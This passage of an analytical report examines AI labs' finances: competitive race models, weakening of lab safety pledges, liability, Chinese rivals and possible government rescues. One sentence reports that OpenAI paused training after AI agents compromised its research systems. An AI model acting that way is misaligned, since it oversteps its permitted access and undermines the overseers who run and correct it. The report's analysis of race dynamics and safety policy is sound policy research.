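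That could change if OpenAI's ordinary business stopped being worth protecting. The company still has large reserves and expects its revenue to at least double next year, so its owners have plenty to lose. If revenue stayed near $50 billion through 2027 while payments for compute kept rising, their position would be much closer to that of the owners who get nothing from the safe plan. If OpenAI then took needed resources from Codex or advertising to pay for a last attempt at AGI, that would be far better evidence of gambling than anything it has done yet.

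## Does financial pressure weaken safety practice?

A lab that needs revenue can release a model sooner by testing it less. It has more reason to hurry its safety testers than to dismiss them, because testing is fairly cheap compared with the revenue lost to a delay. Suppose a new model would add $10 billion a year to a lab's revenue, and the lab employs 100 safety testers at $1 million a year each. Dismissing them all would save $100 million a year, while releasing the model one month earlier would bring in about $830 million.

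A rival's progress can tempt even a lab with plenty of money to weaken its safety practices. Most theories of why labs do this are about rivalry, so they apply to financial pressure only where money changes what a lab gains by winning or loses by coming second.

### The trade-off between speed and caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

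A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the team's "enmity", or how much it minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, n teams know nobody's capability, including their own, and all choose the same level of safety. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, so the cut also adds ε/n to its chance of causing a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when:

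s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the teams take full precautions. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ = 1, including cases where teams know more about each other.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
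| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Financial pressure could affect both the number of labs in the race and their enmity, which is how strongly each lab wants to keep its rivals from winning. A lab whose investors paid for dominance has more to lose by coming second than Alphabet does, so weak finances may raise its enmity. A shortage of money may also drive some labs out of the race. In the simplest case, the precautions labs take depend only on the number of labs multiplied by their enmity, so five labs with an enmity of 0.4 take the same precautions as two labs with an enmity of 1. Lab failures might therefore make AI no safer if the surviving labs became more desperate to win.

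The model assumes that every precaution costs speed, which is too pessimistic for safety work that also makes a product more reliable.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving every company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it can make AGI either more or less dangerous, depending on whether the market is above or below a critical size. A funding squeeze would therefore delay AGI in this model without necessarily making it safer.

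### Does a shared catastrophe deter anyone?

In Tan's model of a race to deploy AGI, even a very large danger does not make every competitor careful. The model builds on the economics of investing early to beat a rival.

Two players compete for a prize worth V. Deploying first costs I. With probability π the AI is safe, and the second player gets a share S of the prize while the first keeps the rest. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each player D. Their expected results are:

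First to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Deploying first is better whenever V is greater than I ÷ [(1 − 2S)π], however large D is.

Suppose two players are racing to deploy an AI that has a 50 percent chance of being safe. The first to deploy spends 10 and wins 60 if the AI is safe, while the other spends and wins nothing. If the AI is unsafe, the resulting catastrophe costs each player 100. The first to deploy then expects to lose 30 and the other expects to lose 50, so both rush, although neither would lose anything if both held back. If the catastrophe cost each player 1,000 instead, the expected losses would be 480 and 500, and going first would still be better by 20.

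The result depends on strong assumptions. Each player compares only going first with going second, so the model assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous AI. It also assumes that second place is worth almost nothing. In the example, the players would stop rushing if the one in second place received at least a third of the prize. Tan models two countries but argues that the catastrophe would also cancel out of the comparison with more players, which requires that it harm them all equally.

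These assumptions fit today's AI companies poorly. OpenAI and Anthropic both earn tens of billions of dollars a year, so second place is still valuable, although a lab that expects AGI to give one company the whole market might behave as Tan predicts. The costs of smaller accidents also fall mainly on the lab responsible, so it would still consider them in its decision.

Tan finds a further problem when a player believes its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose the player thinks its own AI has a 55 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50 percent chance. By its own estimate, going first then reduces expected harm by an extra 5 units if a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, and by 50 if it would do 1,000. The players most worried about catastrophe may therefore hurry the most.

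Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that a large shared danger can support restraint. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development, and each bears the same cost if either accelerates. Suppose first place is worth 100 and second place 20, and a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 50 to 75 percent, an expected gain of 20. If the cost to each country is 10, both accelerate, but if it is 30, neither wants to accelerate as long as the other holds back.

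But each country would still accelerate if it expected the other to, so a race can continue even when the danger is large. The models disagree because in this one two careful countries can avoid the danger, whereas Tan assumes somebody will deploy anyway. Which model fits a lab better depends on whether the lab believes its rivals would slow down too.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) apply similar reasoning to two companies that care only about profit. The danger grows as AI capabilities get further ahead of safety research, and a disaster would end both companies' profits. When the danger is low, both companies race. When it is high, racing is no longer a stable outcome, and each company slows down out of self-interest. In between, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to maintain if the companies can hide their most capable models from each other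 for a while.

This model has the clearest connection to finance because, in it, companies that care less about distant profits are more likely to race. A higher cost of capital makes distant profits worth less today, so it could weaken restraint even in labs that are far from bankruptcy. However, the model assumes that developing AI costs nothing, so it leaves out the most obvious way a higher cost of capital would slow a race, which is by making development more expensive.

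In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates that three racing labs would go from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a shared limit on research, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to about 4 percent. Gan attributes roughly two-thirds of the difference to the contest for first place.

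These numbers illustrate an argument and are not predictions. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a published scenario, then sets the strength of competition so that the labs choose that speed. In the model, income from customers does not affect the labs' decisions, so there is no revenue gap. The model is more useful for comparing remedies. If every lab had to devote a quarter of its compute to safety but could still race, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54 percent.

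### What people did in an experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each extra round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

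The player who went furthest won a prize of 100 units, but a winner who had made Unsafe choices could lose all their money from the game. The maximum risk of this loss was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had played Unsafe in six of ten rounds had a 36 percent chance of losing it all.

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. People's general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10 percent group later.

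They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The strongest was imitation. When a participant had just played Safe and the race was level, the odds that the participant would play Unsafe next were about 1.8 times higher if the opponent had played Unsafe.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each step a participant was ahead was associated with about 26 percent lower odds of playing Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis excluded participants' first moves. In contrast, the estimates suggest that participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent were more likely to play Unsafe again the further ahead they were.

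The experiment modestly supports the idea that labs copy each other's haste. It provides much less evidence about financial pressure, because no participant had investors, debts or a shortage of cash. The danger also fell only on the participants, whereas an unsafe AI could hurt people outside the company. Participants saw every move their opponent made, but a lab may not know how thoroughly a rival tested its latest model, so it might respond to a quick release as if it were a careless one.

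### What the labs' safety policies say about rivals

Anthropic is the clearest case of a lab changing its safety policy because of competitors. It published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The old policy required the company to stop training a model that reached a given level of capability unless it could be certain the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

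In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause dangerous AI development. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation to Business Insider.

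The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, for AI that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as those it already uses for less dangerous models. Its recommendation for the industry is much stricter, and would probably require enough security to stop well-funded groups from stealing the model. Anthropic promises to follow such recommendations only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

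GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the February change did not lower any of the company's existing protections. Anthropic also promised to match a competitor's safety measure that is more effective than its own and costs about the same. Competition can therefore lead Anthropic to strengthen its safety practice, though it can also give the company an excuse to weaken it.

People close to the company disagree about how much changed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an Anthropic employee argues that the policy had always included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers made no similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong version replies that earlier policies read as unconditional promises, and that making them conditional is a massive change. The commenter has the better argument about the practical effect,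 because a conditional promise lapses without the announcement a company would have to make to revise an unconditional one.

Anthropic's reasoning resembles Tan's point about players who trust their own AI more. Anthropic argues in its policy that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do frontier safety research. It also acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means it removed the rule before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind.

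A shortage of money does not explain the change well. Anthropic lost over $8 billion in 2025, but by February its revenue was growing rapidly and lenders were offering it billions for computing equipment. Around the same time, according to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no single company could slow down without government involvement. Google has large profits from other businesses, so their shared reason probably has more to do with rivalry than with weak finances.

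The effects of rivalry and financial pressure are still hard to separate completely. Anthropic depends so heavily on its newest models that a long pause could lose it most of its business. As the company became more successful, the cost of honouring a pledge to pause rose from a small amount in 2023 to an extremely large one in 2026, even though the company could more easily survive the loss by then.

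In its charter, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). The project must also be "value-aligned", and because the clause names nobody else to judge this, OpenAI can keep racing by deciding that no rival qualifies.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. Altman's support is only weak evidence that financial pressure has not affected OpenAI's attitude to safety, because a general slowdown would let a lab that is losing money spend less without falling behind.

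Later that month, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to safety controls and audits, but the accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan argues that it will therefore not slow the race, though the audits could still make development safer at the same speed.

### Have labs cut testing or safety staff?

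The best-known loss of safety staff came in May 2024, when OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team after both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. The team worked on keeping future AI under control. Tan notes that several researchers who left leading labs that year complained that the labs were putting release schedules ahead of safety.

Their complaints are useful evidence because they come from people who saw the decisions from inside. The complaints suggest that commercial pressure affected safety work, but they don't show whether that pressure came from investors, rivals or managers' own ambitions. The team's closure is harder to interpret, since OpenAI may have disbanded the team partly because its leaders had left. The closure also doesn't show how much safety research continued in other teams.

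Release dates are even weaker evidence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 nineteen days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, but it could have finished most of its testing before OpenAI's release and simply chosen when to announce its model. To show that pressure had shortened testing, an outsider would need to know how long the lab had planned to test and why it stopped.

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in July 2026 after AI agents compromised its research systems. The company was already under financial pressure, so the pause is evidence against the view that such pressure weakens safety practice. But the danger had already caused a visible problem inside the company. A lab may respond well to an incident and still spend too little time looking for dangers nobody has seen.

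This record supports a link between competition and weaker safety promises, but it does not show that the labs with the weakest finances test their models least.

### Commercial and legal reasons for caution

Customers can make safety profitable. Suppose a bank pays a lab $20 million a year for AI that answers account holders' questions, and the AI starts giving out other people's account details. The bank can cancel the contract and buy from a rival. A lab that needs revenue therefore has a strong reason to prevent failures its customers would notice.

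Trout argues that market forces are best at preventing accidents like this, which harm the people who buy a product, and worse at preventing catastrophes that mostly harm everyone else. The bank has little reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon. A lab short of money might therefore keep improving reliability while cutting research into rarer dangers.

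A serious accident could also damage the whole industry, as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident damaged nuclear power, but each lab would bear only part of that damage. Trout also points out that a lab cannot keep all the benefits of its safety research, because rivals can use it too. Both problems lead labs to spend too little on safety even when their finances are sound. He lists financial distress as a separate problem, since a company fighting to survive may give less weight to later harm.

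Legal liability can restore some of the missing incentive. In the numerical example of Tan's model, each player's expected payoff is 20 higher if it deploys first, and its AI has a 50 percent chance of failing. An additional penalty of slightly more than 40, which the first player would face only if its AI failed, would therefore remove the advantage of deploying first. The penalty can change the decision even if it is much smaller than the harm from the catastrophe.

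But the lab must be able to pay, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no court left to make it pay. Tan therefore proposes that a lab deposit money before deployment and lose it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. This would be hardest on labs with little cash, which might have to delay a release until they could raise the deposit. It might do little to deter a company that expected AGI to be worth far more than the deposit.

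Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose information to investors, so Anthropic takes a legal risk if it misdescribes its safety work to them. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that it might soon reach its threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. Its safety policy calls for detailed public reports and at least one outside reviewer once it reaches that threshold. Readers of the prospectus could therefore check whether Anthropic went on to publish those reports.

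Disclosure does not force a company to test its models more. Anthropic can remove sensitive details from its reports, and it describes the goals in its published safety plan as public aims rather than hard commitments. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a public purpose. This gives them some protection if they delay a profitable release for safety reasons, but it leaves the decision to them.

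Cooperation could reduce what labs lose by being cautious. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 trial, and Felstead suggests that labs could also share compute for safety work, so that a lab short of resources would not have to neglect it. Companies worry that such cooperation could break competition law. An agreement to pause development would relieve the most pressure, but it would probably also face the greatest legal difficulty, because a competition authority could treat it as an agreement to restrict output.

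## Who gains if money becomes scarce?

Who gains depends on why money is scarce. If lenders turn nervous while customers keep buying AI, anyone who already owns chips benefits, because fewer new chips will compete with theirs. Even an indebted neocloud could do well, provided its interest rate is fixed and it doesn't need another loan soon. If lenders turn nervous because customers have cut back, the price of renting chips falls too, and the same neocloud could fail.

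### What each kind of company would cut and buy

The table also includes developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Most of the best-known ones are Chinese.

| Kind of company | Would probably cut first | Could buy from others |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with other large profits, such as Alphabet | Chip orders they can still cancel | Data centres, power connections and stakes in labs |
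| Labs that depend on investors | Side projects and free use | Spare compute and small startups, if they have cash |
| Neoclouds | Data centres without a signed customer | Very little, since they would more likely be selling |
| Open-weight developers | Their largest training runs | Rented compute and staff from failed startups |

These are guesses based on each company's position, though OpenAI has already cut side projects such as Sora.

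Companies that earn profits from other businesses have less spare cash than their size suggests. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* reports that the combined free cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026. But they could pay for data centres from failed neoclouds by building fewer of their own. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI, so buying one at half price would save about $19 billion.

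Among the labs, Anthropic has enough cash to be a buyer. OpenAI also has large reserves, but it is spending them quickly and might have to sell a bigger stake in itself if money stays scarce for long.

### Would customers stay with the companies that built first?

Kshirsagar and Chen argue that the build-out could reshape the market permanently even if it never earns back its cost. In their account, a cloud company that writes off chips over six years when they last only three reports half their true yearly cost, and they call the difference a "capital subsidy". Understating the cost makes the company look more profitable, which helps it raise money and rent compute cheaply to a partner lab. The lab can then charge businesses low prices. By the time the real costs show up, those businesses would need months of engineering, new security approvals and retraining to change suppliers.

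The subsidy is the weak step in the argument, because an accounting assumption doesn't provide cash. The assumption helps a company only if investors misread its accounts, but Kshirsagar and Chen themselves note that Barclays analysts had already cut their profit forecasts to allow for shorter chip lives.

Their estimate of the revenue gap, more than $1.5 trillion a year by 2030, is also much less certain than it looks. They start with $250 billion to $300 billion of yearly capital spending and add $40 billion to $50 billion for replacing chips sooner. They divide the total by a required return of 15 to 20 percent, which gives about $1.7 trillion to $2.3 trillion of required revenue. This wrongly treats the return on capital as the share of revenue available for capital spending.

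Short chip lives explain little of the result. An extra $50 billion of spending adds $250 billion to required revenue if spending is 20 percent of revenue, or $333 billion if it is 15 percent. Their gap is larger than Bain's $800 billion mostly because they subtract only $200 billion to $300 billion of revenue, whereas Bain expected $1.2 trillion. If they subtracted $1.2 trillion, their method would give a gap of roughly $0.5 trillion to $1.1 trillion, about the same as Bain's.

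Kshirsagar and Chen's analysis of competition doesn't depend on that number. If more compute keeps producing better models, they expect the companies with the most compute to stay ahead. If models stop improving, they expect early leaders to keep their customers only where switching is hard. In October 2025, they thought models were levelling off and that the difficulty of switching would protect the leaders.

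Models have improved greatly since then. Anthropic also overtook OpenAI in revenue within a year, which would have been very hard if OpenAI's customers were locked in. Today's market looks more like the case in which compute decides who leads. Large companies have an advantage in that case too, but they have to keep spending to maintain it.

Kshirsagar and Chen are more persuasive about what follows a crash. After the telecom bust, newcomers could build a business on cheap fibre, but a newcomer with three-year-old AI chips would face rivals whose chips run models four to five times faster. A failed company's buildings and power connections would still be useful to a buyer who could afford new chips. Servers make up about 60 percent of the cost of owning a data centre, according to Epoch AI, so that buyer would probably be one of today's giants.

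The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, by contrast, expects AI companies to have price wars and thin margins, as airlines do, because they sell nearly the same product (Ma, *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*, 2026). Anthropic's gross margin doesn't yet look like an airline's. Rhodium puts it at about 65 percent, according to Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026).

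### Would fewer labs race less?

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams take more precautions when there are fewer of them, as long as each minds losing as much as before. But when a real lab fails, someone takes over its compute, which changes how far apart the surviving labs are in capability.

The table shows how much compute Google DeepMind and Anthropic would have had, in millions of H100 equivalents, if OpenAI had failed at the end of 2025.

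| Who takes OpenAI's compute | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.58 | 1.19 | Google by 33% |
| Half each | 2.45 | 2.06 | Google by 19% |
| Google takes it all | 3.32 | 1.19 | Google by 179% |
| Anthropic takes it all | 1.58 | 2.93 | Anthropic by 85% |

An even split of the compute would leave two bigger labs in a closer race, and a little haste could decide which came first. If one lab bought it all, that lab could slow down and still lead, though the other might take risks to catch up. Compute is only a rough measure of capability, but the example suggests that who buys it matters more than the number of labs.

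The failure of weaker labs might change even less. If Meta and SpaceX stopped training frontier models and none of the three leading labs bought their chips, the leaders would be as close to each other as before.

Labs could agree on limits more easily if there were fewer of them. Five labs form ten pairs of rivals who must trust each other, while two labs form only one. However, an agreement between two American labs would leave out open-weight developers, who are not far behind. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes tests in which Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten tries, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times.

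It isn't clear that the field is shrinking in China. In June 2026, JPMorgan's Alex Yao saw the market narrowing to a small group of leaders, according to Digital Today. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* discusses the roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies that have closed in two years, but most were presumably small, so the closures are weak evidence of how many companies can train a large model. And The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reports that three big companies from other parts of the tech industry have started building their own models.

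### Can Chinese developers afford to keep up?

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Zhang (张) gives the estimates behind this figure in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*.

| Company | Annualized AI revenue |
|---|---|
| ByteDance | $4.0 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | $1.8 billion |
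| Moonshot AI | $1.0 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1.0 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |
| All six | $11 billion |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | $105 billion |

The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover access to their models, so they exclude other AI income. Alibaba's AI-related products brought in $1.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $7.3 billion. Using that annual figure would raise the six firms' share to about 15 percent. Some of the six are also growing very fast. Zhipu's annualized revenue rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August, according to Bianews.

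China has a revenue gap too. Rhodium expects 13 listed Chinese companies to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, compared with about $800 billion of data-centre investment in the United States. The six firms' revenue equals about 8 cents per dollar of the Chinese spending, while OpenAI and Anthropic's equals 13 cents per dollar of the American spending. Both figures omit other companies' AI income, but China's gap is probably at least as large relative to its spending.

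Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which fund AI from their other businesses, are under financial strain. Their combined free cash flow went from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Alibaba's profit fell 75 percent in the second quarter, and it then sold about $10.2 billion of new shares, according to Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*.

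Chinese AI companies rely more on shares and bank loans for outside money, and have made little use of bonds. Bianews reports that Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan by selling shares in the first eight months of 2026, up from about 9 billion in all of 2025. Trouble in the American bond market might therefore have little effect on them, but a fall in share prices would hurt them. DeepSeek looks especially exposed because Rhodium estimates that it is valued at 163 times its revenue, compared with 21 times for Anthropic. Using the higher revenue estimate in the table, its valuation would still be about 74 times revenue.

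The state supplies about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI. It supplies 47 percent of the investment in chips and servers, and banks, most of them state-owned, supply another 14 percent. Rhodium expects more aggressive state investment to keep favouring chips over labs. DeepSeek is a partial exception. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, it is now partly state-owned, and its valuation depends on expected state support.

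A shortage of chips can also limit AI developers. Tencent's capital spending gradually fell in 2025 because it had trouble getting chips. Supply has since improved, as Chinese factories make more chips and Nvidia's H200s become easier to buy. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a very large model entirely on Chinese-made processors, according to Fortune (2026). As long as a developer has more money than it can spend on available chips, a mild funding squeeze would change little.

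### How cheap Chinese models widen the American gap

An American lab loses revenue both when customers switch to a cheaper model and when it cuts prices to keep them. *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) links Chinese competition to OpenAI's price cuts on its GPT-5.6 models and to Anthropic's decision to drop a planned price rise for Sonnet 5. Competition among the American labs probably contributed too.

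Price cuts hurt profit far more than revenue. Suppose a lab sells $10 billion of AI that costs it $5 billion in compute. It cuts prices by 40 percent and customers respond by using 20 percent more. Revenue falls to $7.2 billion and compute costs rise to $6 billion, so the lab has $1.2 billion left instead of $5 billion. Usage would have to reach five times its original level to restore that profit, unless the lab also found a cheaper way to run its models.

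Open-weight models push prices down especially hard because their developers can't control what other companies charge to run them. On August 26, 2026, Zhipu released GLM-5.3-Flash for download and began offering it on the OpenRouter marketplace at a promotional 50 percent discount. Zhang reports that 12 other companies were selling access to it a day later, and 26 by mid-September, eight of them for less than Zhipu charged. Zhipu's share of the model's use on OpenRouter fell from 88 to 22 percent in 20 days.

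DeepSeek gets only about 8 percent of what customers spend on its models, so an American lab can lose a sale to a cheap Chinese model whose developer earns almost nothing from the sale.

Few customers have switched so far. Fortune (2026) reports that 6.1 percent of AI-buying businesses in Ramp's data paid for platforms that serve open-source and Chinese models in July, up from 4.5 percent in January. Chinese models look much stronger on OpenRouter, where they held the top five places by weekly token use in mid-July, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But token counts overstate their share of spending. If models that cost a tenth as much supplied half of all tokens, they would receive only 9 percent of the spending. For now, American labs probably lose more from having to match low prices than from losing customers.

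Cloud companies can profit from either kind of model. Zhang reports that Amazon began offering Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in October and will share the revenue. Moonshot wants up to 30 percent of what the big American clouds earn from Kimi K3. If money became scarce and customers switched to cheap models, Amazon could still rent out its chips, while OpenAI would have to find another way to pay for its own chips.

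### Would a government rescue a failing lab?

The US government could help American labs without spending anything by keeping cheap foreign rivals out. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using covert methods to build Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has warned of further sanctions. China says accusations that its companies illicitly copy American models are groundless. Banning such rivals would let American labs charge more, so their customers would pay to narrow the gap between revenue and capital spending.

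A lab has also lost sales because of government policy. In June 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before offering its two most advanced models to foreigners. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign, so it turned the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that other countries keep open-weight models as a partial safeguard against losing access again.

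Defence contracts are a more direct form of support, but so far they are small. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The full $200 million would cover less than two days of OpenAI's current cash burn.

A loan guarantee could be far larger. OpenAI suggested a government backstop for data-centre financing in November 2025, then backed away after an outcry. Sam Altman said the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, ruled out a federal bailout. He reasoned that the country had at least five major frontier companies, so others would replace any that failed. That reasoning would be much weaker if a funding shortage had already reduced the five to two.

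Lenders might expect a rescue whatever officials say, and the expectation alone would change what a lab could borrow. Suppose lenders want an average return of 5 percent on a one-year loan and get nothing back if the lab fails, unless the government repays them in full. They would charge these interest rates:

| Chance that the lab fails | No rescue expected | Rescue expected in half of failures | Rescue certain |
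|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.7% | 10.5% | 5% |
| 20% | 31.3% | 16.7% | 5% |

Without a government rescue, a lab that doubles its risk of failure pays nearly twice the interest, which gives it a reason to be careful. A certain rescue removes that reason, because the extra risk no longer raises the lab's interest. A lab might even make larger commitments to improve its chances of rescue, because a government would find it harder to let the lab fail if banks and pension funds would fail with it.

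Shareholders would be more cautious if they expected a rescue to wipe them out, but lenders would still have little reason to restrain the lab. A government could limit the danger by setting conditions for a rescue in advance, such as outside safety testing or a cap on new borrowing. It could also arrange for a stronger company to buy the failing lab, which would protect lenders but leave even fewer competitors. American officials might find it hard to refuse help to a leading lab while China was supporting DeepSeek.
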